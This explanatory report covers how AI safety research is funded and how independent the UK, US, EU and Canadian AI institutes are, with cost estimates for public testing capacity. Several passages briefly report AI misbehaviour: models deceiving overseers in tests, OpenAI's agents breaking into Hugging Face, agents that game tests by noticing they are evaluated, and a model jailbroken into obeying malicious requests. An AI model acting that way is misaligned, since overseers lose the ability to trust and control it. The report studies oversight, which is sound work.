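NSF ran its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave the program $5 million, equal to a quarter of the planned budget. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered up to $1.5 million per project for up to four years, long enough to cover most of a doctoral student's training.

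Little of this research was about frontier AI. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, most of them on robots, self-driving cars, power systems or the general theory of safe learning. Only two, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois, were clearly about generative AI. The program also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a study of how people trick chatbots into giving dangerous instructions would probably not have qualified. The last deadline was in January 2024.

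The Alignment Project is a better match for the subject because it funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on controlling systems that don't. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million. It drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and Stanford researchers trying to make the results of training more predictable.

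New partners added £12 million before the awards. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about 21 percent of the final £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, so the industry's full share was larger. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open another round in summer 2026. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar program that year is now unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

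The UK AI Security Institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, which offers universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. An earlier program supports 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as hospitals and power grids, according to the institute's *Grants*.

Canada pays for four projects within the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research organization funded by governments, foundations and corporations. The four bring CIFAR's AI safety program to 16 projects. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that each of the four gets C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. A grant of that size might pay for a postdoctoral researcher and some computing, but not for a laboratory.

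The developers also pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies in late 2023. It has raised more than $10 million. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until Meridian began closing down in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that the same four companies founded, then took over. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees that together received more than $5 million. They include Caltech, the University of Toronto, the University of Illinois and nonprofits such as FAR.AI.

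The newest American program is AI Forge, which NSF developed with DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It funds university research on how AI models reach their decisions, how to keep them under control, and how to make them resist attack. AI Forge capped its first projects at $1.5 million and 12 months each. Its website lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects so far.

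| Funder or program | Amount | Period | Recipients | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million; over $1 billion expected | 2025; 2026 | Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Resolution | A main donor may hold large AI investments |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | Fiscal 2023–24 | US universities | No developer among its partners |
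| Alignment Project | £27 million | First round, launched 2025 | 60 projects at universities and elsewhere | £5.6 million from OpenAI; Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute |
| CIFAR, for the Alignment Project | C$165,000 per project | 2026, one year | 4 Canadian university projects | Joins the developers in the same coalition |
| UK Challenge Fund | £50,000–200,000 per project | From March 2025 | Universities and nonprofits | None stated |
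| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since late 2023 | Universities, nonprofits and companies | Four developers helped pay for it, and their industry group runs it |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project | First cycle, 2026 | US universities | Eight developers helped set the agenda |

The amounts are not strictly comparable, because some are commitments, some are budgets and some are limits on a single award. But even if the public figures are off by half, Coefficient Giving spends several times as much as all these programs combined.

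### Who picks the projects

NSF had the strictest rules for outside partners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch the peer review and read proposals and unsigned reviews, but NSF ran the process and made every award. The partners' employees could not take part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF could use the same rules for a program partly funded by AI developers.

Funders have more say in the Alignment Project. A panel assesses each full application, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The final decision draws on these reviews. In principle, a developer could give a low score to a proposal to examine its own model. Anthropic and Amazon were already members of the coalition when applicants read those rules.

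OpenAI joined later. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that OpenAI's money does not influence the existing process and only allows more already-vetted projects to be funded. That is plausible for the first round, since the experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI announced its grant. In a future round, OpenAI would be a member from the start, so the rule about funders' own criteria would matter more.

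The government is also more closely involved than in an ordinary grant. Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks revising their proposals with a "Research Sponsor", and winners normally receive payment monthly, in arrears, after reporting on milestones. Early expert help can improve a good idea's poor plan, but milestones are poorly suited to open-ended research like Rowland's early work on CFCs.

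In AI Forge, the companies exert influence earlier, by helping to choose the questions. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met with officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies and other parts of government. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), they agreed on the research challenges. Each university team must propose work on one of them.

The agenda is still tougher on developers than that history might suggest. One challenge is to find out why an AI system failed after a long series of steps, without seeing inside the model. Another is to build tests that agents can't game by noticing they are being tested. Good answers to either could embarrass a developer. But a consensus tends to leave out whatever one participant strongly dislikes, and the public can't tell which questions, if any, the companies persuaded the government to drop.

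DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum that includes industry, universities and government and will "identify, fund, and manage" the research. NSF's *AI Forge* describes the same arrangement. A Governing Council makes the final selections. If company representatives sit on it, they could help choose among studies of their own products.

Military and intelligence agencies also have a stake in the research they sponsor, because they plan to use these systems. DARPA's report describes one aim as American "AI dominance". An agency that wants to deploy AI has good reason to learn whether it is reliable, much as NASA wanted to know whether shuttle exhaust harmed the ozone layer, but it has less reason to publicize a finding that the technology isn't ready.

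University administrators also influence who can apply, because each university may submit only one proposal per cycle and its administration must endorse it in a signed letter. Administrators as worried about federal money as Ivor van Heerden's were would be unlikely to choose a scientist who annoyed the sponsors.

The awards are also short. Matthew Marge, the DARPA official who runs AI Forge, wrote in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that projects could cost $750,000 to $3 million or more but would last at most a year. A professor can't responsibly hire a new doctoral student on one year of funding. Recipients work under subcontracts and have to demonstrate their results to the council, so the awards are closer to contracts than to grants. The right to publish looks better protected, because the work must qualify as fundamental research, which scientists are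 normally free to publish, and AI Forge expects teams to release what they build under open-source licenses.

### A tenured professor's four needs

Suppose a tenured computer scientist suspects that a popular AI agent hides its mistakes when it works unsupervised for several hours. Her university pays her salary, and the developer can't stop it. If NSF or a philanthropy pays for two students, their funding also comes from outside the industry. She still has to run the agent thousands of times, and she may need information that only its developer has.

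Rare failures are especially expensive to study. If the agent does something dangerous in one job out of 100,000, she needs to run about 300,000 jobs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If each job cost $1, that would be $300,000, much more than a year of a CIFAR grant. Better statistics could reduce the number of jobs needed, and a CIFAR project led by Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta applies tools for estimating rare events to language models. The developer, however, can look for the same failure in its customers' ordinary use, which is already paid for.

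OpenAI concedes much of this. It says frontier companies are in a "unique position" to do research that requires their models and a lot of computing, and calls such work "often difficult for independent researchers". AI Forge promises universities frontier-scale computing and models to address this. In the first cycle, teams get both through the cloud, and the cost does not count toward the $1.5 million cap. There is no fixed limit per project, but each team has to justify its estimate. The Alignment Project offers computing from Amazon Web Services.

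NAIRR, the computing program that NSF leads, is the main American attempt to help academics without tying them to one research agenda. It began as a pilot in 2024, and technology companies donate some of its resources, so professors who use it still depend partly on the industry. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would write NAIRR into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, feared that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies".

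A statute would make NAIRR harder for an administration to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it every year, and appropriated money can easily go elsewhere, as it recently has at NSF. Obernolte is also drafting a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would combine NAIRR with limits on state AI laws. That could help NAIRR pass as part of a larger deal, or tie a popular program to a much more contentious proposal.

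Researchers also need access to the models, which computing power doesn't provide. The professor can pay for the agent like any customer, but the developer may update or withdraw it during her study, and then nobody can repeat her experiment. To examine the model's internal workings, she needs its weights (the numbers that training produces), which developers of closed models keep private.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, she can do all of this without asking permission. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released two such models and then offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for safety work (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits pay for the company's own service, but a scientist who has the weights can continue on other computers if the company loses interest. Open models are the closest thing in AI to the lead and CFCs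 that chemists could collect from the air, but her findings from one may not hold for a stronger closed model.

Developers' terms of service can also hinder outside researchers. They commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but testing the safeguards requires such attempts. A developer that objects can close a researcher's account and possibly sue, and tenure doesn't protect against either. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind companies, and a study of whether an AI agent lies to its users may not count as security research.

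Some researchers have proposed a safe harbor, in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend anyone who tests a model in good faith and reports dangerous flaws responsibly. Developers can reasonably object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and that a published method for defeating safeguards may help people misuse the model. An independent body could address the first objection by vetting the testers, provided the developer did not control who got approved. The second objection justifies a delay before publication, with a fixed end date so that developers can't use the delay to block publication indefinitely.

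Developers can also give selected researchers earlier or deeper access under a separate agreement. Some studies may be impossible without that access, but a professor whose agreement lets the developer approve her paper has given up her right to publish in exchange for it.

### Help and dependence

Company support gets more research done. The Alignment Project's awards average £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. It is also fair for companies to bear some of the cost of checking their own products. OpenAI argues that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that the field needs outsiders whose ideas don't depend on OpenAI's methods succeeding.

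But a company can be sincere about that and still prefer some kinds of outside research to others. The subjects OpenAI mentions when it describes the fund include computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI did not choose these subjects, and they may well matter, but a scientist can study them for years without testing an OpenAI product. The AI Safety Fund has paid for more direct tests, such as the University of Illinois's work on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. However, its remaining money, which the developers' industry group manages, is for "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks.

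Some of the drug trials suggest that a sponsor's control matters more than its money. If so, the Alignment Project is safer from sponsor influence than the AI Safety Fund, because a government institute runs the Alignment Project's selection. NSF's observer rule would make the project safer still.

Researchers' personal ties to companies may matter more than their grants, as stock ownership did in one set of drug trials. An AI professor may consult for a developer, own its shares, or hope to place students there. DARPA says one goal of AI Forge is "a robust exchange of talent" among universities, companies and government. Such exchanges teach academics how frontier models work, which few could learn otherwise. They also give professors more to lose by publishing an unwelcome result, so disclosure rules should cover shares, jobs and consulting as well as grants.

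The Redwood investigation shows that money and access can come from different places. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. Stan argues that this kind of scrutiny is coming to depend on what AI companies are worth, because donors' fortunes do. More immediately, Redwood needed an invitation from OpenAI, though not its money.

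Some evidence suggests that developers will support their critics. Apollo Research, a British group, reported in December 2024 that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sometimes deceived their overseers in tests. All three companies back the AI Safety Fund, which later gave Apollo a grant to build monitors for such deception. One grant can't show how the fund treats critics in general, and Apollo's finding was also useful to companies that wanted to fix the problem. A harder test would be whether developers support researchers whose findings they could address only by delaying a profitable product.

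Patterson could manage without the oil companies because he had other funders, and FAR.AI has tried to protect itself in a similar way. It raised more than $30 million in 2025 from several philanthropies, a university research center and the developers' fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It could probably survive losing the developers' share.

Some company contributions are becoming too large for a government to replace easily. In October 2026 Britain announced a plan under which OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The maximum is more than seven times the first round of the Alignment Project. If either company withdrew after an unwelcome finding, the government would have to find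 a lot of money quickly or do without the work.

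## Are government AI institutes equipped and free to scrutinize frontier models?

No government AI institute yet combines enough money, a legal right to see models before release, and the freedom to publish its findings. The UK AI Security Institute has the money and publishes results, but it sees unreleased models only if their makers agree. The European Union's AI Office has a legal right to demand access, but mainly to models already on the market. The US Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, has agreements with five leading developers, but it has a small budget and has stopped publishing its reports.

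Unlike a professor, a government institute may get access to models that developers haven't released, and it can hire people with security clearances to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. But a government that funds research can also obstruct it, as the Atomic Energy Commission's radiation scientists discovered.

### The American center

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

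The center's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The department did not explain the switch, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman became acting head while also directing NIST, which oversees the center.

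The US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That implies about $80 million for the British institute. If each employee cost $300,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Testing an AI agent for a failure that happens once in 100,000 jobs, at a dollar per job, would cost 3 percent of the US center's yearly budget and 0.4 percent of the British institute's.

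The center has better access than its budget suggests. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. All of these agreements are voluntary. The federal agency that crash-tests cars can buy any car it wants from a dealer, but without an agreement, an AI tester can buy access only to products already on sale, with whatever safeguards the maker has added.

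### The end of public reports

In June 2026 White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. The *Journal* described the halt as a pause while the administration carried out a new executive order, and linked it to fears that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models for the government's own use.

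The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, gives much of the testing of frontier models to other agencies. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. Companies may then give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them, though an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order was giving a new group the work that the center was already doing.

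The center has also had a limited role in release decisions. In June the offices of the White House cyber director and science adviser asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. If the White House relies on private test results for such a decision, it is hard for anyone else to judge whether the decision was too strict or too lax.

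Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 30 to let the center publish again. In his letter (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he supports the NSA's classified work but argues that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In 2025, the center reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested.

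That warning is useful, but the American government had an interest in the result. The Commerce Department wants American AI to win, so it has more to gain from publishing a Chinese model's failures than an American one's. The center could best show that it is impartial by publishing equally thorough tests of American models, but the halt prevents that.

### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

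Critics told the AP they feared the administration might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that a closer connection to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, because the White House had already dealt with OpenAI directly, and an office the White House ignores can't influence a release. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the center's budget, and some members were already trying to raise it before anyone reported a change in whom the center answers to.

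The arrangement's informality is itself a problem. On paper, the center still answers to NIST and the Commerce Department. If a report disappears, an inspector general would want to know who had the authority to stop it and who used that authority. An informal request may leave little to examine, whereas investigators looking into how NASA's press office weakened climate news releases could at least examine an office with written duties.

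The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It announced in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but without a law behind it, it may struggle to make a reluctant company comply.

### A bill to make the center permanent

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026, for a bill that would write the center into law, Roll Call reports. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032 and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

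The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet say how much the center needed. He also proposed lifting a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, and withdrew that too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favored more than $20 million but wanted to settle the figure later.

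After the committee's vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In November the center was still getting $10 million a year. As with NAIRR, a statute would make the center harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the center "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no minimum.

The extra money would not restart the public reports either. A legal duty to publish, with an exception for dangerous details, would do more for the center's independence than another $10 million.

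### What Britain can test, and who has to agree

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department and has more than 100 technical staff. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. It runs its own tests and funds outside research, including through the Alignment Project's grants.

One of its evaluations shows what a well-funded public tester can do. In April 2026 the institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to a limited group of organizations. The first tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier.

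In the second test, which was closer to a real attack, the institute built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. It estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Three successes in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The network also had no defenders, as the institute pointed out, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. But the test was an outside check on a claim that some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating to advertise its model, and independent tests can expose exaggerated claims of danger as well as of safety.

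The British institute needed Anthropic's cooperation to run these tests, because Mythos was not on general sale. The institute can test released models as a customer and can download open-weight models and examine them in full. But it needs a developer's consent to see a model before release, test a version without safeguards, or learn how the developer trained it. A company that disliked one evaluation could refuse to take part in the next, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

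A company's consent might not be enough for the British institute to test a new model. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

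A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By then Anthropic had kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. The company announced that only a set of American organizations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

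British and American officials confirmed the request, although the American official did so anonymously. The evidence that the request has ended is weaker. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relies on the Telegraph's report, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when the story was published.

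A short delay for security can be reasonable if a model is good at finding software flaws. But Britain's institute had about eight times the American center's budget and still could not count on getting access to the model. British ozone scientists did not have this problem, because no foreign government could stop them from measuring the air above Halley Bay.

### Access by law in the European Union

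The European Union can evaluate models without the developer's consent in some cases. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Under Article 92 of the Act, the office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the law, or if the model might pose a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can require access through the developer's software interface or other technical means, including source code.

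The European Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Neither CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute has comparable powers.

The law also lets a panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so a professor could get legally backed access to a closed model without signing the developer's terms. Of these systems, this one comes closest to giving scientists the freedom that chemists had with lead and CFCs, though the professor would still be working on a question set by the Commission.

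The biggest gap is before release, because the Act generally does not cover a company's research and testing before it puts a model on the market. If a developer keeps its strongest model for its own use, or sells it only in America, the office's right to examine it is doubtful at best. Britain can sometimes examine such a model with the developer's permission, but the EU may have to wait for a product launch.

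A legal right to examine a model is also of little use without people who know how to do it. The Commission has said the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on policy or on promoting AI in Europe. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help in evaluating models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The contractors will need monitoring for conflicts of interest, since a firm that tests models for the Commission may also want to sell services to the companies that make them.

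### Canada's two research streams

Canada's AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024, has C$50 million for five years, or C$10 million a year. That is less than the American center gets, but Canada divides the work in a way that larger countries could copy. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses, while CIFAR, a research organization that helps pay for the Alignment Project, funds research on questions that scientists propose.

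This division resembles the American distinction between contracts and grants. If ministers lost interest in a risk, a professor with CIFAR money could keep studying it and would still be paid by a university. But the institute has no special legal power to obtain models, so its professors have no better access to them than other professors do.

### The four needs

| Body | Secure salaries | Project money | Access to models | Right to publish |
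|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Government jobs, but no permanent head and no law requiring the center to exist | $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with five developers | White House officials have halted public reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government jobs | About $80 million a year | Voluntary before release, and the US government has intervened | Publishes evaluations, but relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests |
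| EU AI Office | Commission jobs, with duties set by law | Commission funds, including about €9 million for outside testing help | Legal right, mainly after a model reaches the European market | Must protect trade secrets, with no general duty to publish evaluations |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | University salaries for the professors it funds | C$10 million a year | No special legal right | Strongest for professors with CIFAR grants |

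The British institute is the best equipped of the four, and the EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position. The American CAISI has good access for the moment, but the White House decides what the public learns from it. If these bodies worked together, Britain's testers could use Europe's legal powers, and Canada's professors could publish the findings. Trade secrets and national security would make this hard to negotiate.

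All four governments also want something from the AI industry. Britain wants OpenAI and Anthropic to help equip its new biosecurity laboratory, and the AI Office is supposed to both promote and regulate European AI. Europe may find it easier to criticize the leading models because American companies make most of them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had little to lose from research on gasoline. That advantage could disappear if the United States treated a fine on an American developer as a trade dispute.

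### How much secrecy does security require?

Some secrecy is necessary. A report listing flaws a model had found in hospital software would help criminals until the flaws were fixed, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might be dangerous for much longer. Companies may also share more with testers who can keep trade secrets.

Test questions also need protection because developers train models on huge amounts of text, so a model may learn the answers to any widely available test. In October 2026, Scale AI released results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISSI. Scale kept the test data private so that models could not train on it, its policy chief said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

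Scale could still publish the scores. It tested about 30 models on questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. The models were typically right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 percent. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. The center had chosen the subject, but Scale announced the findings, and Meta, which makes AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

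Readers need to know how a test was run as well as its scores. Critics of the bisphenol A studies could object to insensitive rats and missing positive controls because the researchers had described their experiments. An AI test can go wrong in similar ways, since a model given too little time or clumsy tools will look safer than it is. Readers of the British report on Mythos could see that the model had only ten attempts and faced no defenders, and discount the result accordingly.

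The NSA's tests of AI models are classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The administration met with technology companies in August to settle a review process for closed models, but it was unclear whether the public would see the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

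The federation wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the classified assessments. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But the ones the federation names work mainly for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Livermore was a similar laboratory, run by the University of California for the Atomic Energy Commission, and that arrangement did not keep Arthur Tamplin from losing his staff. Such centers could protect the assessments from company influence, but not from the government's interests.

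A better rule would have the institutes publish their methods, the number of attempts and the overall scores when a model is released, but withhold test questions and usable attack details. They could publish the details of fixable flaws after the repair. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could check whatever stayed classified, because its auditors can hold security clearances and don't answer to the White House.

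## What would comparable public capacity for AI cost?

A useful amount of public capacity to study frontier AI would cost about $260 million to $695 million a year at late-2026 prices. That would pay for 50 secure university posts with small research teams, a testing institute with 250 staff, and a computing facility able to train large research models. The range is wide mainly because computing prices vary.

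The estimate adds up five costs:

Annual cost = (staff × full cost per person) + (processor-hours × price per hour) + model access + secure facilities + outside grants

The full cost of a person includes pay and benefits. A processor running all year runs for 8,760 hours. Model access is the amount testers pay to run developers' models, and outside grants go to scientists who work outside the institute. Professors' salaries come from surveys, and processor prices come from price lists. The number of processors, the cost of model access and the high figure for institute staff are assumptions, and readers can substitute their own.

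### The price of a processor-hour

The low case uses the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 and still common in AI research. Completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The high case uses the $14.04 an hour that Amazon's cloud business charged for the much newer B300, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. A B300 does more work in an hour, so the high case also buys more computing.

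Most advertised prices fall between the two. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists November medians of $3.92 for the H100, $4.61 for the H200, $7.99 for the B200 and $9.32 for the B300. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a late-November price of $10.85 for the B300.

These prices fell until recently. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100 dropping from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to about $2.80 in late 2025. As demand caught up with supply, on-demand H100s sold out in February 2026, and contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 the following April. Amazon charged $3.93 an hour for an H100 in March 2025. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) puts Amazon's October 2026 price at $5.97, which is 52 percent higher. A public program renting from Amazon on a fixed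 budget would have lost about a third of its computing in that time.

Buyers who can commit for a long period pay less. Sarı's median for a reserved B300 is $5.02, a little over half the on-demand price, although the two medians come from different groups of providers. Agencies that don't know next year's budget can't easily sign such contracts, so unstable funding makes computing more expensive for them.

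### Fifty professors and their teams

A full professor of computing costs an estimated $265,000 to $473,000 a year in salary and benefits. The low case uses the 2025 median salary from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, which is $203,943 for nine months' work at the American departments it surveyed. It adds an assumed 30 percent for benefits and leaves the professor to find summer pay elsewhere. The high case extends the 90th percentile nine-month salary, $272,983, to twelve months and adds the same 30 percent.

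An endowment pays out a small share of its value each year, so the sum needed is the yearly cost divided by the payout rate. American colleges set an average rate of 4.7 percent in fiscal 2025, according to the *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*. In Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices FY 2025* (2026), 45 percent of institutions aimed for exactly 5 percent and another 46 percent aimed for a rate from 4 to just under 5 percent.

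At a 5 percent payout, endowing one lower-cost professor takes $5.3 million, and endowing 50 takes $265 million. At a 4 percent payout, endowing one higher-cost professor takes $11.8 million, and endowing 50 takes $591 million.

The lower payout rate is safer. College endowments earned an average of 6.6 percent a year over the past 25 years and now spend 4.9 percent. That leaves 1.7 percent for growth, less than inflation over the same period. A chair that pays out 5 percent might support a professor comfortably at first and fall short twenty years later.

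Endowing a professorship doesn't necessarily fund a new post, as universities' gift minimums show. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Standard on Endowment Types Gift Minimums* lists a $2 million distinguished professorship, but only the $5 million professorship can create and fully fund a new senior post. Washington University's medical school raised its minimum for an endowed professorship from $2 million to $3 million in January 2025, WashU Medicine reports. At a 4.7 percent payout, $3 million yields $141,000 a year, well below the median computing professor's salary even before benefits. A donor could therefore give $150 million for 50 chairs at that minimum without creating a new job, because the university might award the titles to professors it already employs.

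Suppose each professor also gets two postdoctoral researchers, eight processors running all year, and $100,000 to $300,000 for access to commercial models. A postdoctoral researcher costs $115,000 to $138,000 a year with benefits, based on the Computing Research Association's figures. For model access, $300,000 would cover one search a year for a one-in-100,000 failure.

The whole program then costs $39 million to $102 million a year, and the professors' pay is a quarter to a third of that. Endowing the whole program would take at least $790 million. It makes more sense to endow the salaries, which most need protection, and to pay for the rest with grants from several funders.

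### A testing institute with 250 staff

The low case assumes $300,000 per employee. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports paying experienced AI safety researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. The high case assumes $500,000 because a public institute has to hire from the same pool as the developers. A staff of 250 would therefore cost $75 million to $125 million.

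Five hundred processors running all year would add $12 million to $61 million. Model access is assumed to cost $5 million to $20 million. For outside grants, the high case is about $36 million a year, enough to repeat the Alignment Project's £27 million first round annually, and the low case is half that.

Secure facilities are harder to price. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged version of the American testing center, called CAISI+, with its own high-security computing. It estimates a setup cost of $155 million to $275 million, or $15.5 million to $27.5 million a year if spread over ten years. Some of that money would presumably buy processors, so adding it to the cost of the rented ones may count some computing twice.

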